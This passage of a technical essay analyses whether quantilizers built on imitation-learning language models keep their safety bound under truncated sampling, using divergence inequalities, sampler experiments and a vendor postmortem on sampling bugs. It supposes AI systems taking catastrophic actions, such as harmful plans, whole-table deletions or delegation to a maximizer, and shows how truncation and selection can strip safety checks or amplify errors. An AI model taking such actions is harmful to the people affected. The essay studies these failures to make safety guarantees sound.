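In all six fragile models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. A typical failed response opens with a sensible first step, then turns into a random string of words partway through and continues until the limit. La Rosa had another language model label a sample of responses without being shown the temperature. It labelled all eight of Llama-3.1-8B's overlong responses at temperature 1.3 as degenerate, and all eight at 0.7 as coherent reasoning that hit the limit.

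This looks a lot like a model making one error and never recovering. A constant 0.5% chance of permanent collapse at each token would ruin 87% of answers of 400 tokens, about the median length on MMLU-Pro, and 65% of answers of 212 tokens, the median on GSM8K. On GSM8K, 51% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers reached the length limit. The fit is rough, but it suggests that a small error rate per token can explain a large collapse.

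Truncation helped where plain sampling collapsed. At temperature 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over several levels of numerical precision, was 7% with plain sampling, 16% with top-p, 27% with top-k, 40% with min-p and 49% with top-nσ. Even top-nσ only about matched the 48% that plain sampling reached at temperature 0.7, and greedy decoding scored 54%. Roush and colleagues found that top-nσ usually allows only one token, so its accuracy may hold up at high temperatures mainly because temperature rarely affects which token is chosen.

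On the six robust models that La Rosa ran with truncation, no rule improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, with an upper confidence bound of 9.0 points, so the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. La Rosa also notes that in Ding and colleagues' own evaluation of Min-k, top-k, top-p and min-p scored within a point of one another on GSM8K at temperature 1, and that the samplers' scores diverged only above temperature 2.

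The study's main weakness is its small number of questions. The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were the first 50 in the file and were all about business, although Llama-3.1-8B showed the same large drop on a second set from 14 subjects. La Rosa measured only accuracy, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. In a small check with it switched on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro instead of 3, possibly because errors have more chances to occur in longer outputs. Three of the models in the truncation tests were chosen because they had already collapsed, so the recoveries are little evidence of how often a model needs truncation.

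### The settings people actually use

Most systems run at temperatures where truncation made little difference in these tests. When La Rosa checked in July 2026, the default temperature was 0.6 in the files for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces. Mistral suggested 0.15 in its model cards.

Truncation is often on by default too. llama.cpp's server applies top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 together unless the user changes the settings. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that the default settings of the library they used can truncate more strictly than the chosen rule alone. Someone who means to sample from an imitator's full distribution may therefore unknowingly sample from a truncated one and so measure the wrong M.

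### What about pretrained imitators?

La Rosa's results don't carry over directly to pure imitators. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share the same pretrained network and differ only in their post-training, yet Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. If post-training can halve the loss, the pretrained network might lose more or fewer points than either model. Schaeffer and colleagues included pretrained models in their search, but they tested only word problems and considered only the best score at any setting.

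Garcés Arias and colleagues offer evidence from open-ended text. Instead of generating anything, they went through 5,261 pieces of human writing (fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports) and checked, token by token, whether each rule would have allowed what the person wrote. They used five open models, from GPT2-XL to Falcon2-11B. These are the averages:

| Rule | Probability the models give to the removed tokens | Share of human tokens removed |
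|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5% | 5.3% |

The two columns are nearly equal, so people choose tokens from the tail about as often as the models predict, or slightly more often. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the poor quality of plain samples on tail tokens that are "over-represented in the aggregate". On average, the tail doesn't seem to be over-represented, at least when these five models continue human text. We would expect this from Kalai and colleagues' argument about calibration.

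Truncation therefore has a real drawback. In a 1,000-token document, top-p at 0.95 would have excluded about 47 of the words or word fragments that the writer chose. Nouns, verbs and other content words are affected most. Epsilon and eta sampling exclude fewer human choices for the number of tokens they keep. With Falcon2-11B, epsilon sampling kept an average of 39 tokens per step and removed 6.2% of the human choices, whereas top-p at 0.9 kept 53 tokens and removed 10.1%. Classifiers using only a text's predictability and its variety of phrases could also distinguish the output of the usual decoding methods from human writing almost perfectly in many settings, although the settings included some that produced very repetitive text.

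Even if the tail has the right total probability, plain samples can still be worse than human text because the probability is on the wrong tokens. LeBrun and colleagues' small models had this kind of error: they gave garbled text too much probability. You can't detect such an error from the totals in the table. Suppose a quarter of the 4% outside top-p at 0.95 is on junk, and the models underrate good rare words by the same amount. The totals would not change, but plain sampling would put at least one junk token into 63% of 100-token texts.

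## How accurate must the tail be for the quantilizer's bound to hold?

A quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as its base distribution does. If the base is a trained imitator that produces catastrophic actions with probability M(C), the quantilizer's chance of a catastrophe is at most M(C)/q. The human rate P(C) affects this bound only as far as the model reproduces it. A model that puts a junk token into most of its texts could therefore still be a safe base, provided the junk is harmless.

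MIRI gives the example of an AI system that is asked to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan as long as the base distribution gives it very low probability. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one human plan in 1,000,000 is of this kind and q = 0.01. With the human distribution as its base, the quantilizer chooses such a plan with probability at most one in 10,000. If the imitator adds excess mass of one in 10,000 to these plans, M(C) is 0.000101 and the limit rises to 0.0101, or about 1%, which is 101 times as high.

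To keep the limit at one in a million with q = 0.01, a designer needs M(C) to be at most one in 100 million.

### What a low training loss guarantees

Maximum likelihood minimizes KL(P‖M), so we might hope that a small enough divergence would guarantee a small M(C). We can derive what it guarantees from the definitions. Take the most favorable case, in which people never cause a catastrophe and P(C) = 0. All human actions are then outside C, where the model has only 1 − M(C) of its probability. Even if it spreads that remainder perfectly, each human action gets only 1 − M(C) times its true probability. The divergence is therefore at least −ln(1 − M(C)), which rearranges to

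$$M(C)\;\le\;1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)}.$$

For small divergences, the right-hand side is almost equal to the divergence itself.

| KL per action (nats) | KL per token, for 1,000 tokens | Largest possible M(C) | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 63% | None |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.995% | 99.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.00000000001 | One in 100 million | One in a million |

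A divergence of 0.01 nats for a whole 1,000-token action would be far better than anything researchers have shown for a language model. One of the small models of LeBrun and colleagues was at least 0.2 nats per token above the minimum. Yet even with a divergence of 0.01 nats, the quantilizer's bound would be 99.5%. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million takes a divergence a million times smaller.

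A cleverer proof can't improve on this, because mixing a perfect model with catastrophic junk produces exactly the worst case in the table.

When P(C) is above zero, the standard tool is Pinsker's inequality. Total variation is the largest amount by which P and M can disagree about the probability of any set of actions, and C is one such set. So

$$M(C)\;\le\;P(C)+\mathrm{TV}(P,M)\;\le\;P(C)+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)}.$$

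If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the square root of half the divergence is 0.07, and dividing that by q = 0.01 gives 7, which sets no limit. Reducing the square root to one in 100 million would require a divergence of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ nats.

Pinsker's inequality is wasteful for rare events, because it allows the same error whether the true probability is one half or one in a million. We can do better with the squared Hellinger distance. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) uses a Pinsker-type inequality in which this distance is at most the KL divergence. That also holds for the version in Foster and colleagues' analysis, the sum of (√P − √M)² over all actions. Merging all the catastrophic actions into one can only reduce the distance, so (√M(C) − √P(C))² is at most KL(P‖M), and

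$$M(C)\;\le\;\left(\sqrt{P(C)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)}\right)^2.$$

If P(C) is one in a million and the divergence is 0.00000001 nats, M(C) is at most 1.21 in a million. At q = 0.01, this limits the quantilizer's probability of C to 0.0121%, compared with 0.01% for a perfect imitator. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser limit of 0.7% for the same model. But at 0.01 nats, even the better formula gives no useful limit, because it allows M(C) to be just over 1%, and dividing that by q gives a value above 1.

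None of this is evidence that M(C) is high. A divergence of 0.01 nats is compatible with any M(C) from zero to about 1%, and the upper end requires the model to put all its misplaced probability on catastrophes. If a model has 1% excess mass and one part in 10,000 of that falls on C, the excess adds one in a million to M(C). I expect most of a good model's errors to be typing mistakes, wrong dates and muddled arguments, but that is a guess the training loss can't confirm.

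### Nobody can observe the divergence

A designer can't calculate KL(P‖M) from the loss on new text either, because that loss also includes the unknown entropy of P. Suppose an imitator has a loss of 2,000 nats per document. To show that the divergence is at most 10⁻⁸ nats, the designer would need to know the entropy to about twelve significant figures.

Comparing models gives only a lower limit on the divergence, as it did for the small models of LeBrun and colleagues. Even if every rival does worse than the best model, the comparison doesn't show how close the best model is to P, because all the models may share the same error.

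Even if the exact entropy were known, sampling error would be a problem. Suppose the loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 100 nats, an invented but modest figure for long texts. Measuring the average loss to within 0.01 nats would then take about 100 million documents, and measuring it to within 10⁻⁸ nats would take about 10²⁰.

Learning theory can bound the error without measuring it, but the numbers are no better. If P(C) = 0, M(C) can't exceed the squared Hellinger distance between P and M, which Foster and colleagues' bound limits. For the earlier network with a billion 16-bit parameters, lowering that bound to one in 100 million takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ demonstrations, even if some setting of its parameters matches the human distribution exactly.

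### A cap on the density ratio

The guarantee a quantilizer needs is a cap on how far the model overestimates. Suppose that for some constant c,

$$M(a)\le c\,P(a)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Then M(C) ≤ cP(C) for any set C, so the chance of a catastrophe is at most cP(C)/q, even if nobody knows which outputs C contains. With c = 2, P(C) at one in a million and q = 0.01, the limit is one in 5,000, compared with one in 10,000 when c = 1. The argument also works for any other non-negative cost function, because the quantilizer's density relative to P is at most c/q.

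The condition is also necessary if we want protection against every possible C. If the model makes some action 1,000 times too likely and that action is the only catastrophic one, M(C) is 1,000 times P(C).

Softmax gives every string some probability, so no softmax model can strictly satisfy the condition if there is even one string that people would never produce. A weaker version allows exceptions. Let δ be the total probability under M of the actions that break the cap. Then M(C) is at most cP(C) + δ, and the limit is (cP(C) + δ)/q. δ has to be about as small as P(C) to keep the exceptions from dominating the limit.

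Maximum likelihood doesn't control this ratio, because it mainly penalizes underestimates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a small KL(P‖M) is typically all we can expect from training an imitator. In their example, the trusted policy never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it with probability ε/2. KL(P‖M) is then less than ε, but an agent that copies the imitator perfectly has an infinite KL divergence from the trusted policy. If ε = 0.01, the imitator takes the action 0.5% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take it half the time.

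They also explain that even a careful imitator would make this kind of error in an unfamiliar situation. As in the outage example, the imitator can't rule out many actions that the demonstrator would never take.

A worst-case guarantee against underestimates wouldn't help much either. A model that gives every human action at least 99% of its true probability could still put the remaining 1% on C. This follows from Finlayson and colleagues' argument, applied to whole actions instead of tokens.

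Measures that run in the other direction do better. The Rényi divergences are a family of distances between distributions with a setting α that controls how much the largest ratios count. For the imitator relative to people,

$$D_\alpha(M\|P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_a M(a)\left(\frac{M(a)}{P(a)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

The Renyi divergence of order α becomes the reverse KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α approaches infinity. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* uses this family of divergences to describe agents that maximize a score while staying close to a base distribution. The best such agent is a quantilizer when α is infinite, but for any finite α the agent may make some actions far more likely than the base distribution does.

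We can use the same family to compare guarantees on the imitator itself. In each row of the table, the divergence is 0.01 and P(C) is one in a million. We get the KL limits and the α = 2 limit by merging all actions into two, catastrophic and safe, and solving for M(C). The last limit is c = e^0.01.

| Guarantee | Largest possible M(C) | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖M), maximum likelihood | 0.00996 | 99.6% |
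| KL(M‖P), reverse KL (α = 1) | 0.0016 | 16% |
| Rényi divergence at α = 2 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Log of the largest ratio (α = infinity) | 0.00000101 | 0.01% |

Reversing the direction of the KL divergence improves the limit by a factor of six, and using the largest ratio instead of the average improves it by a further factor of more than 1,000. Only the limit in the last row is close to the human rate.

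All the measures in this direction require P(a), which nobody can compute for human text. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* suggests estimating the largest ratio from a batch of samples, which works if both distributions are models. Even then, the batch can easily miss the actions that matter. If the model gives an action a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples have only about a 1% chance of including it.

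The cap also doesn't make the quantilizer useful. In an example from the same post, an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles but can't solve them the way a person does, so its imitation of a person usually fails. A quantilizer with that base distribution is unlikely to solve the puzzle unless q is very small. Here the imitator assigns too little probability to correct solutions, which hurts performance but not safety.

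### An imitator that underestimates on purpose

One kind of imitator provably stays under the cap. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that weights many candidate models of the demonstrator by how well they have predicted the demonstrator so far. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any model in a set of the best-supported ones gives it. If three models in the set put the chance of deleting a hospital's records at 0.001, 0.0001 and 0, the imitator uses 0. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

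If the true demonstrator is among the models in the set, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. The imitator's own actions therefore satisfy the density-ratio condition with c = 1. Cohen and colleagues use this property in their 2024 paper to show that KL(agent‖demonstrator) is no greater than KL(agent‖imitator).

A quantilizer can use the imitator's lowered probabilities, L(a). It keeps the best-scoring actions until their total under L reaches q, then divides their probabilities by q. Each action's probability is then at most L(a)/q, which is at most P(a)/q, where P is the true human distribution, so Taylor's original bound holds for P. With q = 0.01, it holds even if the imitator leaves 99% of the probability unassigned. If more than that is unassigned, the quantilizer cannot reach q and should ask a person. Rescaling L to sum to 1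 would be a mistake, because if the imitator left 90% unassigned, the rescaled probabilities could be up to 10 times P(a).

The requirement is harder to meet for long actions. If the imitator loses a constant share of its probability at each token, a 1,000-token action keeps at least 1% of the total only when that share is at most 0.46%.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. At one point, it halved the probability of a recommendation, from the best-supported model's 0.22 to 0.11.

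The theoretical guarantees are much weaker than this result. The paper proves that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is finite, so requests become rarer over time. If the half-million models have equal prior weight, the proven upper bound on that sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. A general theorem also guarantees that, over long runs, an event stays unlikely under the imitator if it would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator. With the toy problem's settings, that theorem gives a nontrivial bound only if the event's probability under the demonstrator has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point.

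A bigger obstacle is that one of the candidate models must be exactly right, an assumption Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. The set of models must also be large enough to keep the true one, and the size needed depends on the true model's prior weight, which nobody knows. If every setting of a billion-parameter network had equal prior weight, the set would have to include models with an extremely small share of the support, and the imitator would ask for help almost constantly at first.

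Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe finding a practical approximation as an open problem. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action might be a step toward one. But where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks with the same architecture and training text could easily overestimate the probability of the same action.

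### How well can anyone know P(C)?

Even for a perfect imitator, with c = 1, the bound is useful only if P(C) is small. A designer who examines N independent human demonstrations and finds no catastrophe can conclude with 95% confidence that P(C) is below about 3/N. This is because the chance of finding none is (1 − P(C))^N, which falls to 5% when P(C) is about 3/N.

For a quantilizer with c = 1, the limit is then 3/(qN). At q = 0.01, that is 300/N, which is below 1 only after more than 300 demonstrations. A limit of one in 10,000 requires 3 million clean demonstrations, and a limit of one in a million requires 300 million. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% changes the 3 to about 14, so the number of demonstrations required grows less than fivefold.

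Carey's experiments used between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations. If we treat each one as independent and assume none contained a catastrophe, the limit at q = 0.01 would be 79% for the smallest dataset and 8% for the largest. The demonstrations in a toy control task can't contain a real catastrophe, but a company that records a few thousand decisions by its employees would get similar limits.

The rule limits P(C), not M(C), so a clean training set doesn't show that the model trained on it is clean. Checking samples drawn from the model is a different test. The rule also requires the reviewer to recognize every catastrophe, but some harmful plans look fine until years later. If the reviewer misses half of the catastrophes, the limit doubles.

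The demonstrations must also come from the same kind of situation in which the quantilizer will act. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid handing its task over to a utility maximizer if it treats such delegation as bizarre. Records from before anyone had access to a powerful maximizer would contain no examples of this delegation, however many records there were, so we could learn very little from them about how often people would delegate once they could.

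## Does truncation restore the bound?

A quantilizer can draw from a truncated imitator as easily as from a plain one. Its chance of a catastrophe is then at most M_trunc(C)/q, where M_trunc(C) is the probability the truncated model gives to catastrophic actions. Truncation helps if M_trunc(C) is smaller than M(C), the plain model's probability for the same actions. It probably is smaller for harm that comes from gibberish. But truncation can raise the probability of harmful actions written in ordinary words, and the possible increase grows exponentially with the length of the action.

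### What truncation gets right

Removing even one token makes every text that needs it impossible. Li and colleagues treat this as pruning in their work on truncated decoding trees. Each text is a path through a tree, and cutting a branch removes every text whose path includes it.

A quantilizer can't choose an action that has zero probability under its base distribution, however well the action scores. A plain imitator doesn't rule out any string this way, because it gives every string some probability.

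Truncation also makes derailment rarer. Suppose a payment order has 100 tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of being junk, and one in 10,000 orders containing junk does serious harm. Junk then adds about 9.5 in a million to M(C). A truncation rule that prevents 99% of junk draws reduces this to about 0.1 in a million.

Truncation also removes some plausible errors. If a model copying an eight-digit account number gives each right digit a probability of 0.99, plain sampling gets at least one digit wrong in 7.7% of orders. Top-p at 0.95 removes every wrong digit. But this works only when the right digit has a high probability. If the right digit has probability 0.7 and one wrong digit has 0.25, both top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 keep the wrong one, and rescaling the remaining probabilities makes it slightly more likely.

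### Improbable actions made of probable tokens

In the database language SQL, a command to delete records usually ends with a condition that limits which records it deletes. If the model ends the command with a semicolon instead, the command deletes every record in the table. Suppose the semicolon has a probability of 0.1 and the word that introduces the condition has 0.9. Both truncation rules keep the semicolon. It is an ordinary token, and the harm comes from the effect of the whole command.

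An action can also be very improbable without containing any improbable tokens. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make an action with a probability of about one in 1,000,000. Top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 keep all twenty, because no token is more probable than one with a probability of 0.5 at the same step.

Rescaling then makes the action more likely. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the kept masses at each step, a text of T tokens that survives truncation has the probability

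$$M_{\text{trunc}}(a)=\frac{M(a)}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_T}.$$

*Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) studies this multiplier, which is one divided by the product of the kept masses. Under top-p, each kept mass is at least p, so the multiplier for T tokens is at most 1/p^T. For the twenty-token action with p = 0.95, it is at most 0.95^−20, about 2.8. The action's probability could rise from one in 1,000,000 to about one in 358,000.

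Min-p has no such ceiling, because it sets no minimum on the probability mass it keeps. If the other half of the probability at each step is spread over 25 tokens with 0.02 each, they all fall below min-p's cutoff of 0.025. Only one token is left at each step, so the one-in-a-million action becomes certain.

### How the increase grows with length

A multiplier of 2.8 is tolerable, but it compounds with every token. The table shows how many times more probable a surviving text is under the truncated model than under M. For the top-p settings, these are the largest possible ratios.

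| Kept mass at each step | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (top-p, p = 0.9) | 8.2 | 1.4 billion | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.95 (top-p, p = 0.95) | 2.8 | 28,500 | 2 × 10²² |
| 0.98 on average | 1.5 | 57 | 590 million |
| 0.99 (top-p, p = 0.99) | 1.2 | 7.5 | 23,000 |
| 0.999 (top-p, p = 0.999) | 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In Garcés Arias and colleagues' measurements on human text, the kept mass averaged 0.96 with p = 0.95 and 0.92 with p = 0.9. A 200-token text with an average of 0.96 becomes at least 3,500 times as likely if it survives. At 0.92, the figure is at least 17 million. (Uneven kept masses with the same average only make the multiplier larger.)

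For a quantilizer, the guaranteed limit becomes

$$Q(C)\;\le\;\frac{M(C)}{q\,p^{T}}.$$

If a designer reduces M(C) to one in 100 million, the risk at q = 0.01 is at most one in a million. Switching to top-p sampling at 0.95 for 200-token actions raises that limit to 2.9%.

These are worst cases. The multiplier is large because so few texts survive. If a rule removes exactly 5% of the probability at every step, a plain sample of 200 tokens avoids all the removed tokens only about once in 28,500 attempts, and truncation moves all the probability onto those rare survivors. Most of the texts that gain are harmless. When the kept mass is the same at every step and all actions have the same length,

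$$\frac{M_{\text{trunc}}(C)}{M(C)}=\frac{\text{share of catastrophic actions that survive}}{\text{share of all actions that survive}},$$

where the shares are by probability under M. With M(C) at one in a million, there are several possibilities:

| Share of catastrophic actions that survive | M_trunc(C) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One in 28,500, the same as other actions | One in a million |
| 1% | 0.03% |
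| All | 2.9% |

Gibberish belongs near the top of this table. The human part of C probably belongs in the second row, since there's no obvious reason people would use fewer unusual words when they write something harmful. Harmful actions written in stock phrases or standard code belong further down, because they rarely need an unlikely token. Nobody has measured these shares for real catastrophes, so we don't know whether truncation raises or lowers M(C).

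If truncation removed only junk, the multiplier would be much smaller. With a 0.1% chance of junk per token, 37% of 1,000-token texts contain none, and truncation would make those texts 2.7 times as likely. The ratios are enormous because top-p at 0.95 also removes many words that people do use.

Truncation probably affects post-trained models less. Li and colleagues note that these models tend to be overconfident, so only a few tokens survive truncation at each step. If the model is almost certain of nine tokens in ten and top-p removes 5% of the probability only at the tenth, the multiplier over 200 tokens is again 2.8. But a post-trained model is no longer a pure imitator, so M may be a poor guide to human behavior even before truncation.

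### How different is the truncated model?

*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows how to measure how far two truncation rules diverge over a whole text. Most rules keep the top tokens of the same sorted list, so at any step one rule's allowed set contains the other's. The two samplers can therefore be run together so that they produce identical text until one draws a token that the other excludes.

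They ran min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 this way on 200 grade-school word problems, using Qwen3-1.7B. The two texts had diverged in 73% of cases by 256 tokens and in about 94% by 1,024. But different wording often led to the same answer, and accuracy never differed by more than about 2.4 percentage points in eight comparisons between samplers.

That is mildly reassuring about ordinary behavior, but it is little evidence about rare catastrophes. For the pairs of samplers Khanbayov and Kurban studied, detecting even a one-point difference in accuracy would take roughly 800 to 16,000 prompts with one sample each. All the tasks were short-answer mathematics and science. They also disclose that they used generative AI heavily for the proofs and experiments, although one of them rederived the main results independently.

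Their formula also covers plain sampling, which is the rule that keeps everything. If a truncation rule keeps 96% of the probability at each of 200 steps, the total variation distance between the plain and truncated models is 1 − 0.96^200, or 99.97%. A proof that M(C) is small therefore does not automatically carry over to the truncated model.

The same theorem limits how much truncation can change the probability of any event, including C. To use it to guarantee a change of at most one in a million over 1,000 tokens, a truncation rule could remove only about a billionth of the probability per step, which would leave nearly all the junk in place.

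### Cutting whole actions instead

In principle, a designer could remove improbable actions rather than improbable tokens. The procedure would rank every complete text by its probability under M, remove the least likely texts until their combined probability reached 5%, and rescale the rest once. No text would become more than 1/0.95, or about 1.053, times as likely, whatever its length, so the quantilizer's limit would rise by only about 5%.

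Doing this exactly is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ texts of 200 tokens. Sampling token by token from the trimmed distribution would also require knowing, for each unfinished text, how much of the probability of its continuations lies above the cutoff.

The designer can approximate this fairly easily, however, by drawing 10,000 plain samples, finding the probability that 5% of them fall below, and discarding any later sample below that level. The harder problem is that a text isn't quite the same as an action. One plan can have billions of wordings, and its probability is the sum over all of them. A common plan with many wordings can look rare if the sampler checks only one. A single cutoff also penalizes long texts, because each extra token lowers the probability.

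In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested a version of top-k and top-p that removes the same tokens but rescales all the surviving texts by one common factor. This preserves the texts' original relative probabilities, which ordinary truncation does not. In their toy model with a four-letter alphabet, "ab" is more likely than "ba" before ordinary top-k truncation and less likely afterward. They prove that the KL divergence between the ordinary and rescaled distributions can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

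Multiplying every surviving text's probability by a common factor doesn't solve the quantilizer's problem, because that factor can be just as large. If only one plain sample in 28,500 survives the token cuts, every survivor must become 28,500 times as likely. Whole-action cutting avoids this only because it removes 5% of the texts in total, rather than 5% of the options at every step. That also limits how much junk it can remove. If 63% of texts contain a junk token, cutting 5% of all texts leaves most of the ones with junk in place.

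The common-factor version also produced worse text. Gareev and colleagues couldn't sample from it exactly, so they generated 100,000 truncated texts for each setting and selected 200 by an accept-or-reject procedure. On four pretrained Pythia models with top-p at 0.95, ordinary truncation scored 0.49 to 0.62 on MAUVE, the automatic measure of resemblance to human text, while the common-factor version scored 0.12 to 0.19. Its texts were shorter and more repetitive. The common factor removes the advantage that ordinary rescaling gives varied text over repetitive loops. Truncation removes little probability at each step of a loop, so ordinary rescaling raises the loop's probability much less than that of more varied text.

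Even if truncation could cut whole actions perfectly, it would rank them by likelihood, not by harm. At a perplexity of 12.38, GPT-2 Large's figure for human text, a typical 20-token passage has a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻²². The harmful 20-token action from earlier has a probability of one in a million, which makes it nearly 10¹⁶ times as likely. A likelihood cutoff would therefore remove a vast number of harmless passages before it removed the harmful action.

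### Rare good behavior disappears too

Truncation removes some words that would have prevented harm. Suppose an imitator is writing a ten-step maintenance plan, and at each step there is a 3% chance that it writes "Stop" and adds a safety check, as a careful engineer sometimes would. Plain sampling includes at least one check in 26% of plans. If the more likely words at each step already add up to 0.95, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 removes "Stop" every time, and no plan includes a check. Truncation can remove a refusal in the same way if its first word is unlikely.

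A quantilizer might seldom choose a refusal anyway, because it would score badly on the task. A safety check in the middle of a plan is different because it may lower the plan's score little or not at all. Truncation can also remove corrections along with the junk if a model usually recovers from a mistake by writing an unlikely word such as "actually". Strict truncation similarly prolonged repetition in Hewitt and colleagues' tests.

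The closest evidence on how often truncation would remove a warning comes from ordinary prose, and it doesn't establish the rate. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that the median human-chosen token was first or second in the model's ranking, but the mean rank was between 50 and 155, because writers occasionally choose words from far down the list. They caution that the rate at which truncation excludes single tokens doesn't determine how many whole passages become unreachable, since the excluded tokens may cluster in the same passages.

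Whether truncation removes "Stop" depends on the rule. Epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.0003 would keep "Stop", which has a probability of 3%, and so would top-p at 0.99 if the more likely tokens had a total probability below 0.99. But a more permissive rule also keeps more of the tokens that truncation was meant to remove.

### The sampler also has to work

All these calculations assume that the software draws from the distribution the designer has in mind. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two faults in token selection that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. (The third issue sent requests to the wrong servers.)

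The first fault began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare in context. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled back the change. Truncation offers little protection against this kind of fault, because a rule that ranks tokens by the corrupted probabilities will keep the wrong ones.

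The second fault was in the truncation code. Claude's sampler used top-p, typically at 0.99 or 0.999, and relied on a fast approximate top-k operation to find the most likely tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that the sampler sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. Engineers added a workaround.

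In late August 2025, they deployed a rewrite meant to fix the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a separate compiler bug. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate top-k operation returned completely wrong results. It could drop the most likely token, although the approximation was supposed to risk errors only among the least likely ones. If the dropped token has a probability of 0.98, the others have 0.02 between them, so rescaling makes each one that remains at least 50 times as likely. In a quantilizer's base distribution, a single such step would produce a density ratio of at least 50.

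Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behavior depended on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic rolled back the change on Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and on Opus 3 on September 12, then switched to an exact top-k operation.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments had not caught the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen errors. The postmortem describes degraded answers rather than catastrophes and gives no rate for either sampling fault. But a designer who needs M(C) to stay below one in 100 million also has to count harmful software faults in that total. Testing only the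 model's probabilities would miss a fault that occurs when the sampler uses them.

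## What happens when selection favors the imitator's errors?

An average error rate can greatly understate the danger, because a quantilizer keeps only the best-scoring actions and an action may score well because of an error. Suppose an imitator writes business plans, and a quantilizer ranks them by forecast profit. In 0.2% of the imitator's plans, a misplaced decimal point makes the forecast ten times too high, which puts the plan in the top 1%. With q = 0.01, these plans make up 20% of the quantilizer's choices. If people made the same error in 0.01% of their plans, a quantilizer that sampled from the human distribution would choose such a plan only 1% of the time.

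For a set of erroneous actions E,

$$Q(E)=\frac{M(E)}{q}\times(\text{share of }E\text{ that reaches the top fraction }q).$$

Selection removes errors that always score badly, such as a plan so garbled that it contains no forecast. But errors don't have to score better on average to take over. Suppose the scores of sound actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Another 1% of actions are errors, whose scores have the same average but a standard deviation of 2, because nothing keeps them realistic. The share of errors then depends heavily on q:

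| q | Errors among the selected actions |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 12% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 98% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the errors' scores have the heavier upper tail. A designer who checked a few hundred ordinary samples would find that about 1% were errors, with unremarkable scores.

### How far selection moves an agent

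A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by 1/q, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q) nats, or slightly less if an action straddles the cutoff. The divergence is 2.3 nats at q = 0.1 and 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a q of one in 22,026, and 20 nats to one in 485 million.

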